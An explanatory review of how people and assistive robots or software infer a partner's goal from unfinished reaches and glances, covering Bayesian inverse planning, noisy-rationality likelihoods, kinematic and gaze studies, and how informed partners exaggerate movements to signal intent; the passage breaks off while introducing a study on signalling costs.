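# Inferring a partner's goal from partial actions during real-time collaboration

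## What does it mean to infer a partner's goal from an unfinished action?

Goal inference means working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. In collaboration, it often has to happen while the other person is still moving, because a partner who waits for certainty may help too late. People do this constantly and mostly without noticing. Psychologists study how they do it, and robotics and AI researchers try to build machines that can do something similar.

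Suppose a customer at a coffee counter starts to reach toward two cups, a large one on the left and a small one on the right. A helper wants to have the matching lid ready by the time the customer lifts a cup, but the two sizes of lid are in different drawers. The customer's hand has covered a third of the distance and could still end up at either cup, and the helper must decide which lid to fetch.

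The customer and the helper are taking part in a joint action, which Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich (2006), in *Joint action*, defined as people coordinating what they do, in space and time, so as to change something around them. Nothing in the idea requires both partners to be human. *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, a study of factory work alongside robots, speaks of two or more "agents" with a shared goal, and the helper at the counter could just as well be a robot arm. (An "assistant", from here on, is an AI in the helper's role, whether a robot or a piece of software.)

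A partial action is the part of a movement, or of a longer sequence of steps, that has happened before the goal is reached, such as the third of a reach that the helper has seen. The reach has an immediate goal, grasping one of the cups, and probably a later one, such as carrying the coffee onto a train. *Understanding others' distal goals from proximal communicative actions* (Dockendorff, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) calls these proximal and distal goals, and gives the example of a footballer who dribbles to the midline and only then passes. The dribble achieves the proximal goal and makes the distal goal, the pass, possible. The difference matters to a helper, who may correctly guess "large cup" but still fetch a useless lid if the customer plans to drink the coffee at the counter.

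The customer knows which cup they want, but the helper does not. Reviews such as *Joint Action* (Vesper, Abramova and colleagues, 2017) call these two roles "leader" and "follower". "Informed partner" and "uninformed partner" are better names here because the follower may have to start toward a drawer before the leader's hand reaches its target.

### Reasoning backwards from the action

A person who wants the large cup plans a movement to reach it, and an observer has to work backward from the movement to the goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) gave this inference its standard mathematical form in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. They point out that the problem is ill-posed because many goals fit the same stretch of movement, so the observer needs other knowledge to choose among them.

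That knowledge starts with a list of goals the person might have, here "large cup" and "small cup". The observer also needs a prior, which is how probable each goal was before anyone moved. In joint action much of the prior comes from knowing the partner's task. Sebanz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who sees that the traffic light is red and can predict that the cars will stop without watching any of them slow down. The last ingredient is a likelihood for each observed step, meaning how probable that step would be if the person had a given goal. Bayes' rule then combines them:

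$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{steps}) \propto P(\text{steps} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

For each goal, the observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood of what the person did, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The observer's belief is the resulting set of probabilities, one for each goal on the list.

Suppose the helper sees the reach as a series of short steps, each of which leans left or right. A customer who wants the left cup leans left on only 70% of steps, because hands wobble and the cups are close together, and a customer who wants the right cup leans left on 30%. Before the reach starts, the helper gives each cup a probability of 0.50. The first step leans left. The helper multiplies each cup's probability by the chance of a left-leaning step, which gives 0.50 × 0.7 = 0.35 for the left cup and 0.50 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the right cup. Dividing by the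 sum of the two products gives the left cup a new probability of 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. The helper uses the new probabilities as the prior for the next step. The table also shows the same three steps for a helper who knows that this customer takes the small cup four days out of five.

| Left-leaning steps seen | Belief in left cup, even prior | Belief in left cup, prior of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
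| 1 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 0.76 |

Each step to the left multiplies the odds on the left cup by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and each step to the right divides them by the same amount, so one wobble to the right cancels one step to the left. Even if the prior is even and all three steps point the same way, the helper who fetches the large lid will be wrong about one time in fourteen. This calculation treats the steps as independent once the goal is fixed, but successive moments of a real reach are strongly correlated, and a helper who ignores this will become confident too fast.

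A step that is equally likely under both goals leaves the belief unchanged. If the customer first lifts a hand off the counter, both products are multiplied by the same number and rescaling removes it, so a belief of 0.70 stays at 0.70. Watching more steps like this does not help. Such steps are common in practice. In the block-building task from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot assemble one of two shapes, and the first block can be uninformative because both shapes begin with it. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone mixing batter, who may be making pancakes or muffins.

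Lazarski and Fisac also work through a less obvious case, in which a step fits both goals but fits one better. At one point in their task, the next block must go at the side for one shape, but can go equally well at the side or on top for the other. A builder who never makes mistakes therefore places the side block with probability 1 if they want the first shape and 1/2 if they want the second. If a robot initially gives the first shape a probability of 0.25, seeing the side block raises it only to 0.40. The robot still favours the second shape, so if the person wants the first, it will go on to build the wrong one even though the person made the only correct move.

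### Where the likelihoods come from

The figures of 0.7 and 0.3 above are invented. For most tasks, nobody has a large record of what people do under every possible goal, so an assistant's likelihoods usually come from assuming that people choose better actions more often, but not always. In the most common form of this assumption, the probability that a person takes an action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q measures how good the action is for the person's goal.

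More exactly, Q is what the action gains or costs right now plus the value the person can expect afterwards, if they carry on well from wherever the action leaves them. For a customer who wants the left cup, a step to the left and a step to the right take about the same effort. The step to the right has a lower Q because it leaves the hand with further to go. Researchers normally multiply Q by a number β, so that

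$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(\text{action}, \text{goal}))}{\sum_{\text{all actions}} \exp(\beta\, Q(\text{action}', \text{goal}))}$$

At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best action. This model is called Boltzmann rationality, or noisy rationality. β also controls how much an observer learns from each step. If β = 1 gives the example's probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, then β = 2 gives 0.845 and 0.155, and one step shifts the helper's belief as much as two steps did at β = 1. An assistant with β set too high will therefore treat an ordinary wobble as strong evidence about the person's goal.

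*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), for example, uses a simplified version of the formula for shared autonomy, in which a person and an automated system both act towards the person's goal. An action's score is the distance by which it brings the system closer to the goal, minus a penalty for the person's effort. This score takes little computation, but it accounts for only one step ahead, so a sensible detour around an obstacle would count as evidence against the true goal.

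The historical reason for using an exponential, rather than another function that favours better actions, is Luce's choice axiom from mathematical psychology. Under this axiom, the relative odds of two options do not depend on which other options are available. *LESS is More* (2020) shows that the formula follows if the appeal of an option is also an exponential function of its reward. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, proves the stronger result that, for an agent choosing among three or more actions, this rule is the only one that satisfies a small set of axioms. But Pitis offers the axioms as standards for designing agents. The proof is not evidence that people satisfy them, and in some situations they clearly don't.

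The best-known problem is that the formula counts duplicate actions separately. Suppose the designer of the helper's model lists two left-leaning movements instead of one, passing slightly above and slightly below the cup's handle, each as good as the original. Under either goal, leaning left now looks more probable than it did, and a single left-leaning step takes an even belief to 0.64 instead of 0.70, even though nothing about the customer has changed. Lazarski and Fisac avoid this by merging all actions that have equivalent effects before they apply the formula, which works when someone can identify those actions in advance.

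A deeper objection to noisy rationality is that human mistakes are systematic rather than random noise around the best choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists examples such as framing effects and misjudging small probabilities, and argues that models of people should include the limits on their time and thought. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues had already built a model of this kind in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). Their simulated person plans only part of the way, acts, and then plans again, so a failed attempt or backtracking can be evidence for a goal that the person pursued badly. On sequences with failures and backtracking, the model inferred goals more accurately than the standard methods they compared it with. Noisy rationality is probably good enough when someone is reaching for a cup, but probably not when they are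 assembling furniture from instructions they have misread.

The list of goals is arguably a bigger weakness than the formula. If the customer is reaching for a napkin behind the cups, the probabilities the helper assigns to the two cups will still add up to 1, and three steps to the left will still make it 0.927 confident in one of them. Ghose and colleagues give their robot a finite list of goals and assume that the person keeps the same goal throughout. This is reasonable for a kitchen with a fixed menu, but a list drawn up beforehand could not contain a goal that the person has not yet thought of. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes office work, where people often begin without a fully formed goal and discover or revise it along the way.

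### Two lines of research

Research on how people do this is fairly young. Before Sebanz and colleagues published their 2006 review, cognitive neuroscientists had mostly studied people alone, often by showing them static pictures of others. Sebanz and colleagues proposed that joint action depends on sharing representations with a partner, predicting what the partner will do, and combining the predicted effects of both people's actions. In one experiment they describe, by Knoblich and Jordan, two people tried to keep a circle on top of a moving dot that reversed sharply at the edges of the screen. One person could only speed the circle up, and the other could only slow it down. Pairs gradually learned to anticipate each other, but they did as well as a single person with both controls only when tones signaled their partner's button presses. Sebanz and colleagues wanted much more research on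 people coordinating in real time. *Progress in Joint-Action Research* describes the work that followed, including evidence that partners prepare by forming a picture of each other's tasks, which they use to predict each other's movements.

Inverse planning came out of computational models of reasoning. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals. They told them that each dot was an alien heading for one of the goals, stopped the animation partway, and asked how likely each goal was. When the path so far fit the shortest routes to two goals, people rated the two about equally, and one more step past the obstacle was often enough for them to decide between the two. People also drew conclusions from what the dot had not done. If it went around a wall that had a gap, they rated the goal straight through the gap as less likely.

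The Bayesian model with noisy rationality had a correlation of 0.97 with these ratings when it let the dot change its goal, but only 0.82 when the goal was fixed. An assistant built on the fixed-goal assumption would have a similar problem, because it would keep giving full weight to early steps towards a goal the person has since abandoned. In the coffee example, allowing a 10% chance of switching cups between steps would lower the belief from 0.927 to 0.84 before the next step. A crude rule that used only the dot's latest move did nearly as well as the goal-switching version, at 0.96, and fell behind mainly where the latest moves fitted two goals and the earlier path favoured one of them. The maze results are therefore good evidence that people combine information over a whole path, but weaker evidence that they carry out anything like the full calculation.

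### What changes in real time

The people watching the mazes only had to judge. They could wait for the animation to stop, and their ratings could not change the dot's path. The helper at the counter can't wait for the partner to finish, and the helper's actions can change what the partner does next. Watching longer also delays the walk to the drawer, so the helper needs a belief that is good enough to act on, which may be less accurate than the best one available.

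The customer also responds to the helper's actions. Suppose the helper has seen one left-leaning step, believes with probability 0.70 that the customer wants the large cup, and takes out the large lid. A customer who wanted the small cup might now stop and object, or might accept the large one. Suppose enough customers accept it that, once the large lid is out, those who had wanted the small cup lean left on 60% of steps instead of 30%. If the next step leans left, a helper who still uses the old figures will raise the probability to 0.845, while the correct figures raise it only to 0.73. The first helper overestimates because it treats the effect of its own action as evidence of what the customer originally wanted.

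A customer who sees that the helper is unsure may also exaggerate the reach to make its target clearer. Lazarski and Fisac model situations like this as an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share one objective that only the human knows. The human's best action then depends on what the robot currently believes, and what the robot should conclude from an action depends on the human's whole strategy, including how the human expects the robot to respond. Solving such a game exactly in real time usually takes too much computation, and Lazarski and Fisac obtain a fast solution only for tasks in which one well-chosen action can identify the goal.

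Even these models simplify time a good deal. In both Lazarski and Fisac's game and the collaboration that Ghose and colleagues study, the human and the robot take turns, so the robot always sees a complete step before it has to respond. In the counter example, the helper has to decide while the customer's hand is still moving.

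## How early do unfinished movements and glances give a goal away?

When the customer reaches for a cup, the speed of the hand, the opening of the fingers and the direction of the eyes all depend partly on what the customer is about to do. These are cues, meaning that they inform an observer without being intended to. If the customer deliberately exaggerated the reach so that the helper could read it, the exaggeration would be a signal. Ordinary movements contain information about what comes next, often before the hand touches anything. People use only part of that information, and on its own it is usually too weak to act on.

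### Why a later goal changes an earlier movement

*Corrections in Grasp Posture in Response to Modifications of Action Goals* describes an experiment by Marteniuk and colleagues in which people reached for an object either to throw it into a bucket or to fit it into a hole. The reach itself was the same task both times, but people took longer to reach the object and spent more of the reach slowing down when they were going to fit it. *How Objects Are Grasped* interprets the lower top speed and longer slowdown before fitting as a more accurate approach. This makes sense, since a sloppy grip matters little for a throw but could spoil the fit.

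This requires people to take the second step into account during the first. *Two-step actions in infancy* contrasts two ways of planning such a sequence. A person could start the reach before planning what to do with the object, or could plan both steps together as means to one overall goal. Marteniuk's result supports planning both steps together, because there would be no reason for the reach to differ if people planned it in isolation.

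The way someone reaches for and grasps an object can also show what they plan to do with it. *Communicative modulations of early action components support the prediction of distal goals* (Dockendorff, Schmitz and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work in which people reached faster and opened their fingers wider when they were going to put the object far away. It also describes a tendency to grasp things awkwardly so that the hand ends up comfortable. Someone who picks up an upside-down glass with their thumb pointing down, for example, is probably about to turn it over.

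Mouse cursor movements can show that people plan ahead without helping a software assistant predict their goal early. In *Age-related changes in motor planning for prior intentions*, people moved a cursor to a disk and then took the disk to a target. They reached the disk sooner when the target was large and the fit was easy. But of the five measures of the reach, only its duration changed with the difficulty of the fit, and an assistant can't know the duration until the reach is over.

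Working with a partner also changes how people move. *Sequential aiming in pairs* (Roberts, Maiden and Lawrence, 2021) compared people who aimed at two targets in a row with people who aimed at the first and left the second to a partner. The hand's top speed on the way to the first target averaged 1,123 millimetres per second with a partner and 824 when one person aimed at both targets with one hand. An assistant trained on recordings of people working alone could therefore misread someone working with it.

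### What a movement contains and what people see in it

In *The visible face of intention*, Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues (2014) argued that intentions become visible in the flow of a person's movements. To test this, researchers have to measure both how much information a movement contains about the goal and how much of that information an observer uses, because movements can differ in ways that observers can't see.

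In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics* (Cavallo, Koul and colleagues, 2016), 17 people grasped a bottle either to drink or to pour from it. Cameras tracked the hand, and the researchers calculated 16 features, such as wrist height, at every tenth of the reach. A statistical classifier correctly identified the intention behind 92.3% of movements left out of its training.

New participants then watched videos that stopped when the fingers touched the bottle. One group saw 256 of the movements and chose correctly 51.9% of the time, no better than guessing. Another group saw 100 different movements, which were selected because a model of earlier observers' choices predicted they would be easy to read, and chose correctly 67.7% of the time. In a later study with the same two intentions, *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features*, observers were right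 73% to 74% of the time. Above-chance results in these studies can depend heavily on which movements the researchers show, and a helper at a counter also has to serve customers whose movements are hard to read.

The features that best predicted the observers' choices also came fairly late. Wrist height mattered most 70% of the way through the reach, hand tilt at 80%, and the wrist's sideways position at 50%. Even an observer who knew what to look for would have learned little from the first third of the reach.

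People miss much of the information about intention in a reach, and Scaliti, Pullar and colleagues (2023) examined why in *Kinematic priming of action predictions*. They compared 20 observers with a classifier on 60 reaches, fitting one model to the true intentions and a separate model to each observer's answers. The information about intention lay mainly in the height of the wrist, its sideways path and the angle of the hand. Most observers used wrist height, many made weak use of the sideways path, and only a few used the angle of the hand. The classifier might therefore identify the intention behind a reach that differed mainly in hand angle when most people could not.

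People seem to pick up some of this information unprompted. These experiments force people to choose between two answers, which may make them rely on differences they would normally ignore, but Scaliti and colleagues also gave the same observers a task in which they could ignore the reach completely. The observers saw a reach and then had to say whether a picture showed someone drinking or pouring. They responded faster when the reach matched the picture, and this advantage grew with the amount of information that the particular observer could read in the reach, not with the total amount it contained.

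It is more doubtful that people can tell intentions from movement in an ordinary scene. In *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021) filmed four actors from across a table as they grasped a cup to drink from it or to move it. Viewers saw the whole upper body, but hats hid the actors' eyes. The median score was 50.8% in a laboratory experiment with 30 people, and the average was 46.9% in a preregistered online experiment with 50 people. The online average is more than three standard errors below 50%, which looks more like a consistent mistake than pure guessing. Everyone saw the same 64 videos, so a few misleading ones could have caused it. Rutkowska and colleagues did not measure the movements in detail, so we can't tell whether the information was missing or people failed to use it, but in either case a human helper in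 that seat would have done as well by guessing at random.

### Movement, target and surroundings

An observer can also use the object a person is heading for and the obstacles in the way to predict what the person will do next. In *Online prediction of others' actions*, Stapel, Hunnius and Bekkering (2012) tried to separate the effect of these cues from that of movement. Eighteen students watched videos of a woman who walked a few steps and then began to crawl, either under a table or beside it. A ball lay either on the floor, as her target, or on the table, where it played no part in the action. The video paused halfway through her second step, and the students had to say whether she would now crawl or take another step. Each of the two answers was the right one in half the trials.

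The researchers then repeated the experiment with new participants and altered videos. In one version, they edited the video to move the ball to the other position, so that an actor who had been heading for a ball now appeared to have no target. In the other, a black bar hid the ball. The table groups the results by what the actor was doing when the researchers filmed her.

| What the actor was doing | Original video | Ball in the other position | Ball hidden |
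|---|---|---|---|
| Going under the table to the ball | 73% | 70% | 74% |
| Going under the table, no target | 55% | 57% | 54% |
| Going beside the table to the ball | 57% | 55% | 56% |
| Going beside the table, no target | 56% | 59% | 61% |

Observers still scored high on the same movement when the ball was in a different place or absent. Stapel and colleagues concluded that observers had relied on the way the actor moved. The scene still mattered indirectly, because a person who has to duck under a table to reach a particular spot probably has less freedom in how and when to move, which makes the movement easier to predict.

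The question favoured movement, though. The position of a ball helps predict where someone is going, but is of little help in predicting whether they will start to crawl on this step or the next. A helper choosing between two cups gets much more from knowing where the cups are. In the maze experiment by Baker and colleagues, people saw only a moving dot, with no body movements to read, and still judged goals well from the layout and the path. The students also saw each video four times and always saw how it ended, so they had some chance to learn.

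One of the three actors, unlike the others, stooped as she walked and put both hands forward before she began to crawl. She appeared in only a fifth of the videos, but those videos account for the slightly raised 61% in the table. A person's habits can evidently make their next move easier to predict.

### What glances add

People usually look at an object before they reach for it. *TAVIS* (2026), a benchmark for robots that move their own cameras, cites research that found people look about 400 to 600 milliseconds before the hand moves. *Gaze Prompts* (2026) studied demonstrations that people gave through a robot, and measured to a later moment, when the gripper closed or opened. The last steady look at the next object began a median of 1,667 milliseconds before the gripper closed on it. For the place where the object would go, the figure was 933 milliseconds before the gripper opened.

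These figures overstate what an observer could have known at the time. They come from finding a grasp and then searching backwards for the last long look at the object. Someone watching live sees a series of looks and cannot tell which one will be the last.

In *Analyzing gaze and hand movement patterns in leader-follower interactions*, Cheng, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) recorded what both partners looked at in a fast game with many more choices. Thirty pairs sat at a table set with cubes and glasses, some stacked. The informed partner moved an object or turned one over, and the uninformed partner then had to restore the original arrangement using different objects. The informed partner could choose among 14 things to pick up and 5 to 11 places to put them. Both partners wore eye trackers and gloves with touch sensors, and five cameras followed their hands. The researchers told them not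 to communicate.

The uninformed partners hardly looked at the chosen object until the other person's hand began to move. Their looks at it peaked about 400 milliseconds after the peak in hand start times, which is fast given that there were 14 possible objects. Both peaks come from data pooled across hundreds of turns, which the researchers had stretched or compressed to a common length. The gap between them therefore doesn't measure how long a typical person needed to identify the object, or how often they looked at a wrong one first.

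The uninformed partners found it much harder to anticipate where the object would end up. They mostly looked at the destination just before the object arrived, and sometimes afterwards. The informed partners looked there early, at a median of 2.77 seconds before letting go. They held an object for about 1.5 seconds on average, so a typical look at the destination came more than a second before they picked the object up. Their partners apparently didn't use these early looks. They may not have been able to see them, since both players kept their attention on the table, or may have had no reason to try, since the game did not reward an early guess. The trackers did not record looks at the other player's face, so Cheng and colleagues could not fully rule out communication through the eyes.

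Many glances were also unrelated to the next action. While planning a move, informed partners looked at objects that the other player might need in order to undo it. Both players looked back at places that an object had just left, perhaps to remember the earlier arrangement. A robot that treated every object its partner looked at as the next target would sometimes reach for one that the partner did not intend to touch.

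The informed partner could predict much more when it was the uninformed partner's turn, because only one to three objects could undo the previous move. The informed partner looked at the right object a median of 2.74 seconds before the other player touched it, compared with 1.50 seconds for uninformed partners watching the opening move. Knowing which actions made sense therefore let partners look at the right object more than a second earlier, and this gain is longer than the time by which the eyes usually lead the hand.

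### What machines can predict from part of a reach

A computer with good sensors can follow details that people overlook. Sabbagh Gol, Valkov and Linsen (2025), in *XMTC*, attached 12 small sensors to the fingers and hands of 29 adults, who reached for a bottle, a cup, a knife or a pen on their left or right. The researchers trained a series of classifiers to identify the object and its side from the position of the thumb relative to each finger. Each classifier used a slightly longer part of the reach than the one before. Random guessing among the eight combinations would be correct 12.5% of the time.

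| Time steps seen | Rough share of a typical reach | All eight possibilities | Pen on the left | Cup on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1–2% | 35% | 38% | 20% |
| 200 | 25–33% | 61% | 88% | 37% |
| 380 | 48–63% | 72% | 91% | 54% |
| Whole reach | 100% | 85% | 100% | 77% |

The shares in the second column are based on the length of most reaches, 600 to 800 steps. Step 380 was the last step before anyone grasped an object. The figures for single objects are based on about 35 test reaches each, so they could easily be off by several points.

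At first, the classifiers mainly separated left from right. By step 200, most remaining errors confused objects that people hold in similar ways, the bottle with the cup and the knife with the pen. In one case, the classifiers labelled a reach for the cup as a reach for the bottle until step 890. *Point & Grasp* (2026) found a similar overlap when people shaped their hands for objects beyond their reach. Most objects had distinct hand shapes, but people often used the same one for a cup, a mug and a wineglass. This is the same problem as the shared first block or the batter for pancakes and muffins. Better sensors will not solve it if the hand does the same thing for both goals.

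In a second experiment by Sabbagh Gol and colleagues, participants grasped plain blocks to place, hold or throw them. Accuracy rose from 30% at the start to 73% just before contact and 93% by the end. In a third experiment, participants had to grasp, touch or push the blocks without paying much attention to which block they used. Accuracy began at 22% and never got much above 60%. A movement can't reveal much about which object someone chose if that choice hardly affects how they move.

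All these numbers probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers randomly assigned 80% of the reaches to training and 20% to testing, so the classifiers had almost certainly trained on other reaches by the people they were tested on. *Point & Grasp* reports large differences between users, and a customer new to the system is likely to be harder to predict.

Most headline accuracy figures do not come with a curve like this. In *A Confidence-Aware Multimodal Fusion Framework for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) combined gaze, body movement, hand movement and object positions, giving more weight to whichever source seemed most reliable at each moment. Their system recognized intentions with 91.86% accuracy. That is impressive, but a designer deciding when the robot should start moving also needs to know how much of the action the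 system had seen.

*Joint Prediction of Human Motions and Actions in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Bulanti, Carfi and Mastrogiovanni, 2026) describes a method that updates a belief about the current action at every time step, much as the helper did with the cups. In tests on simulated reaches of 251 steps, the part that forecasts movement needed the first 100 steps, or 40% of the reach, before it could make a prediction. Its forecasts became more scattered when the training data included noise. The simulated arm also followed mathematically optimal paths, which real customers are unlikely to do.

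Gaze can help when the hand movement so far is not enough to identify the goal. *Gaze2HOI* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test built from 7,429 two-second recordings made from the user's own viewpoint. A model receives the first second and has to predict the intention and the movement in the next one. Similar first seconds can lead to different actions, and the paper's model uses gaze to choose between them, giving more weight to steady and recent looks. It outperformed earlier methods at inferring intentions. However, the test excludes recordings of unfinished interactions. This makes the answers easier to score, but it leaves out cases where someone changes their mind, such as a customer who starts to reach for one cup and then stops.

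### From better than chance to sure enough to act

Suppose the helper wants to be 95% sure before fetching a lid, though the right threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be. Starting from an even prior, the helper needs odds of 19 to 1. A movement that observers read correctly 68% of the time, as in the easiest set from Cavallo and colleagues, gives odds of about 2 to 1. The helper would need four such cues, independent of one another and all pointing the same way, to reach 95%, but successive moments of one reach are not independent.

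The prior can easily outweigh a single cue of this strength, as with the customer who takes the small cup four days out of five. Experiments in which each answer is right half the time avoid this problem.

These studies also fix the list of possible answers. Observers chose between drinking and pouring, or between crawling and another step, because the researchers had told them that nothing else would happen. Accuracy depends a great deal on the length of that list. After about a third of the reach, the classifiers of Sabbagh Gol and colleagues were right 61% of the time, where a guess would be right one time in eight. That multiplies the odds on the right answer by 11, while going from one in two to 73% multiplies them by less than 3. The classifiers' result is a much larger improvement on chance, but an assistant that acted on it would still fetch the wrong thing about four times in ten.

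An average also combines clear movements with ambiguous ones. An assistant doesn't need to read every reach early if it can recognize which ones it has read well. People can do this to some extent. The observers in the study by Scaliti and colleagues were more confident about the reaches in which they had picked up more information. For a machine, the useful number is how often the person is reaching for the left-hand pen when the classifier predicts that pen. The 88% in the table is instead the share of reaches for that pen that the classifier labelled correctly. If the classifier also labelled many reaches for the knife as reaches for the pen, the assistant could often be wrong when it handed over the pen, despite the 88%.

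## How do people make their goals easier to read for an uncertain partner?

In most of the experiments so far, people moved as they normally would, and the observer had to interpret their movements. In a joint action, the partner who knows the goal has a reason to make it easier to recognize. A customer who wants the left-hand cup and sees the helper hesitate between the two drawers can swing a hand out to the left early in the reach, which makes the right-hand cup a very unlikely target. The customer still gets the cup, and the helper knows sooner which lid to fetch.

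People can inform a partner by changing how they carry out a useful action, which psychologists call sensorimotor communication. In *The body talks* (2019), Pezzulo, Donnarumma and colleagues distinguish it from pointing, which only communicates, and from language, which needs a code that both people have learned. When two people carry a table, for example, one can push harder towards the spot where it should go, and the other can feel the push. Sensorimotor communication is also available to strangers who haven't agreed on anything first and to footballers who have no time to talk.

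### Effort against recognition

In *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013) set out to provide the missing formal theory of how people make their goals easier to read. They assume that partners try to make the whole joint action succeed, not only their own part of it. Exaggerating a reach for a cup takes extra effort, but it may be worthwhile if it helps a partner choose the right lid.

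In the theory, the informed partner starts from the range of ordinary movements that would reach the goal, since nobody reaches exactly the same way twice. They then avoid the ones that an observer could easily mistake for a movement towards another goal, so the remaining movements lean away from the alternatives. A number λ sets how strictly they do this, and at λ = 0 they move normally.

More exaggeration costs more effort but makes the goal easier to recognize. Leaving out some detail, the informed partner chooses the λ that minimizes

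$$C(\lambda) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\lambda \,\|\, p_0) - w\, S(P_\lambda)$$

Here p₀ is the distribution of ordinary movements and p_λ is the distribution of exaggerated ones. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and it represents everything that makes an unusual movement harder, such as muscular effort and planning. P_λ is the probability that the uncertain partner would assign to the true goal after seeing the movement. The informed partner estimates this probability by simulating how the uncertain partner would interpret the movement. S is an S-shaped curve that rises most steeply around the confidence at which the uncertain partner would decide, and the weight w sets how much recognition counts relative to effort.

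Suppose that partway through an ordinary reach, the customer's hand is on average 1 cm left of the midline for the left cup and 1 cm right of it for the right cup, with a standard deviation of 2 cm in both cases. The customer can move the hand further left than usual, and the helper gets one look at it. With these numbers, the divergence is the square of the extra distance divided by 8. The table shows the divergence and the resulting belief for a typical reach and three helpers. One has no idea which cup to expect, one knows that this customer usually takes the right-hand cup, and one is already almost sure it will be the left.

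| Extra distance to the left | Cost | Belief in left cup, prior of 0.50 | Prior of 0.20 | Prior of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| 1 cm | 0.125 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| 2 cm | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| 3 cm | 1.125 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

If we simplify the S-shaped curve to a straight line and set w to 4, each extra 0.01 of belief is worth 0.04 units of effort. With an even prior, the first centimetre gains the customer about 0.43 for 0.125 units of effort. The second gains 0.35 but takes another 0.375, so 1 cm is the best of these options. If the helper expects the other cup, 2 cm is best. If the helper is already 95% sure of the right cup, even the first centimetre isn't worth the effort. If people behave as the theory predicts, they will signal most when they want something their partner doesn't expect, and hardly at all when their partner already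 knows what they want.

The divergence is a crude measure of effort. In the example, moving the hand 2 cm to the left counts as the same effort as moving it 2 cm to the right, even if one would twist the customer's wrist. Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that they left out muscles and biomechanics. They also say the calculation is demanding, especially working out what the partner would gain from each level of exaggeration, and that it is unclear how a brain could do it.

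### Why the exaggeration comes early

Pezzulo and colleagues first tested the theory on simulated leftward and rightward movements whose paths overlapped heavily at the start. They trained a model on 100 noisy examples of each movement, generated exaggerated versions, and had a simulated observer identify each movement as it unfolded. The exaggerated paths separated soon after the start and returned to the ordinary ones by the end. The observer recognized the correct movement sooner when it was exaggerated.

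In the theory, the informed partner avoids a position only if it would also be likely under another goal, which explains why exaggeration comes early in the reach. Late in the reach, the hand is close to one cup and far from the other, so no such positions are left to avoid. Exaggeration achieves nothing in the first instant either, because every reach starts from the same place. A late deviation is also riskier because it can spoil the grasp, just as football players who disguise the direction of a penalty kick sometimes miss the goal. Early exaggeration gives the other partner more time to use the information.

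To see whether people move like this, Pezzulo and colleagues used recordings from an experiment in *Kinematics fingerprints of leader and follower role-taking during cooperative joint actions* (Sacheli, Tidoni and colleagues, 2013). Pairs had to grasp a bottle-shaped object at the same moment. One partner knew whether to grasp the narrow top or the wide base, while the other knew only whether to do the same or the opposite. The informed partners raised their hands more than usual on the way to the top and kept them lower than usual on the way to the base.

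The model reproduced these paths poorly with λ at zero. Adding exaggeration reduced the error almost to zero, and the best fit came from letting λ change during the reach. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that informed partners may have stopped signalling once they saw the other person move with confidence. The fit offers only limited support for the theory because the researchers chose λ to match the recorded movements rather than predicting it from the effort involved or the partner's uncertainty, and a model that can adjust λ from moment to moment can probably fit many different paths. The result is decent evidence that people move away from the alternative, but it doesn't show whether they weigh effort against benefits as the formula does.

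The theory also implies that how much someone should exaggerate a movement depends on the alternatives. In a simulation with targets on the left, in the centre and on the right, a leftward movement had to deviate further and for longer to be distinguished from a central one than from a rightward one. Someone who overlooks a closer alternative will therefore stop exaggerating too soon. A customer who thinks the helper is choosing between two cups might do this if the helper is also considering a muffin between them.

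### Signals need a partner who can see them

Vesper and Richardson (2014), in *Strategic communication and behavioral coupling in asymmetric joint action*, tested what happens when the partner can't see the whole movement. Two people had to tap a series of targets at the same time without speaking. Each target could be at any of three distances, and only one person knew which came next. Informed partners lifted their hands higher than necessary, and higher still for targets further away, so that the height of the movement showed where it would end.

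The informed partners exaggerated the height of their movements when the other person could see the whole movement, but not when part of it was hidden. In a second experiment, people who had not taken part in the tapping watched these movements, and the exaggerated height helped them predict the target.

When a partner can't see a movement, people can signal its goal through other features, such as its duration. Vesper (2016), in *Which (task) contexts promote sensorimotor communication in human joint action?*, describes a task in which an informed person moved to a target and a partner, who could not see this, then had to move quickly to the matching one. Informed people exaggerated the differences in duration between movements to different targets. In a follow-up experiment, they could also vary how the movement ended. They switched to doing that, and their partners performed better. Vesper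 and Sevdalis (2020), in *Informing, Coordinating, and Performing*, describe a similar adjustment in piano duets. When researchers restricted what the pianists could hear of each other, the pianists lifted their fingers higher, which gave their partner a visual cue.

### Signals fade when they are costly or the partner already knows

An informative movement also has to be worth its cost to the person making it. *Signaling equilibria in sensorimotor interactions* (Leibfried, Grau-Moya and Braun, 2015) varied that cost in a task where two people jointly controlled a movement on a plane, each steering along one dimension. The sender knew where a hidden target was, and the receiver could learn something about it from how the sender moved.

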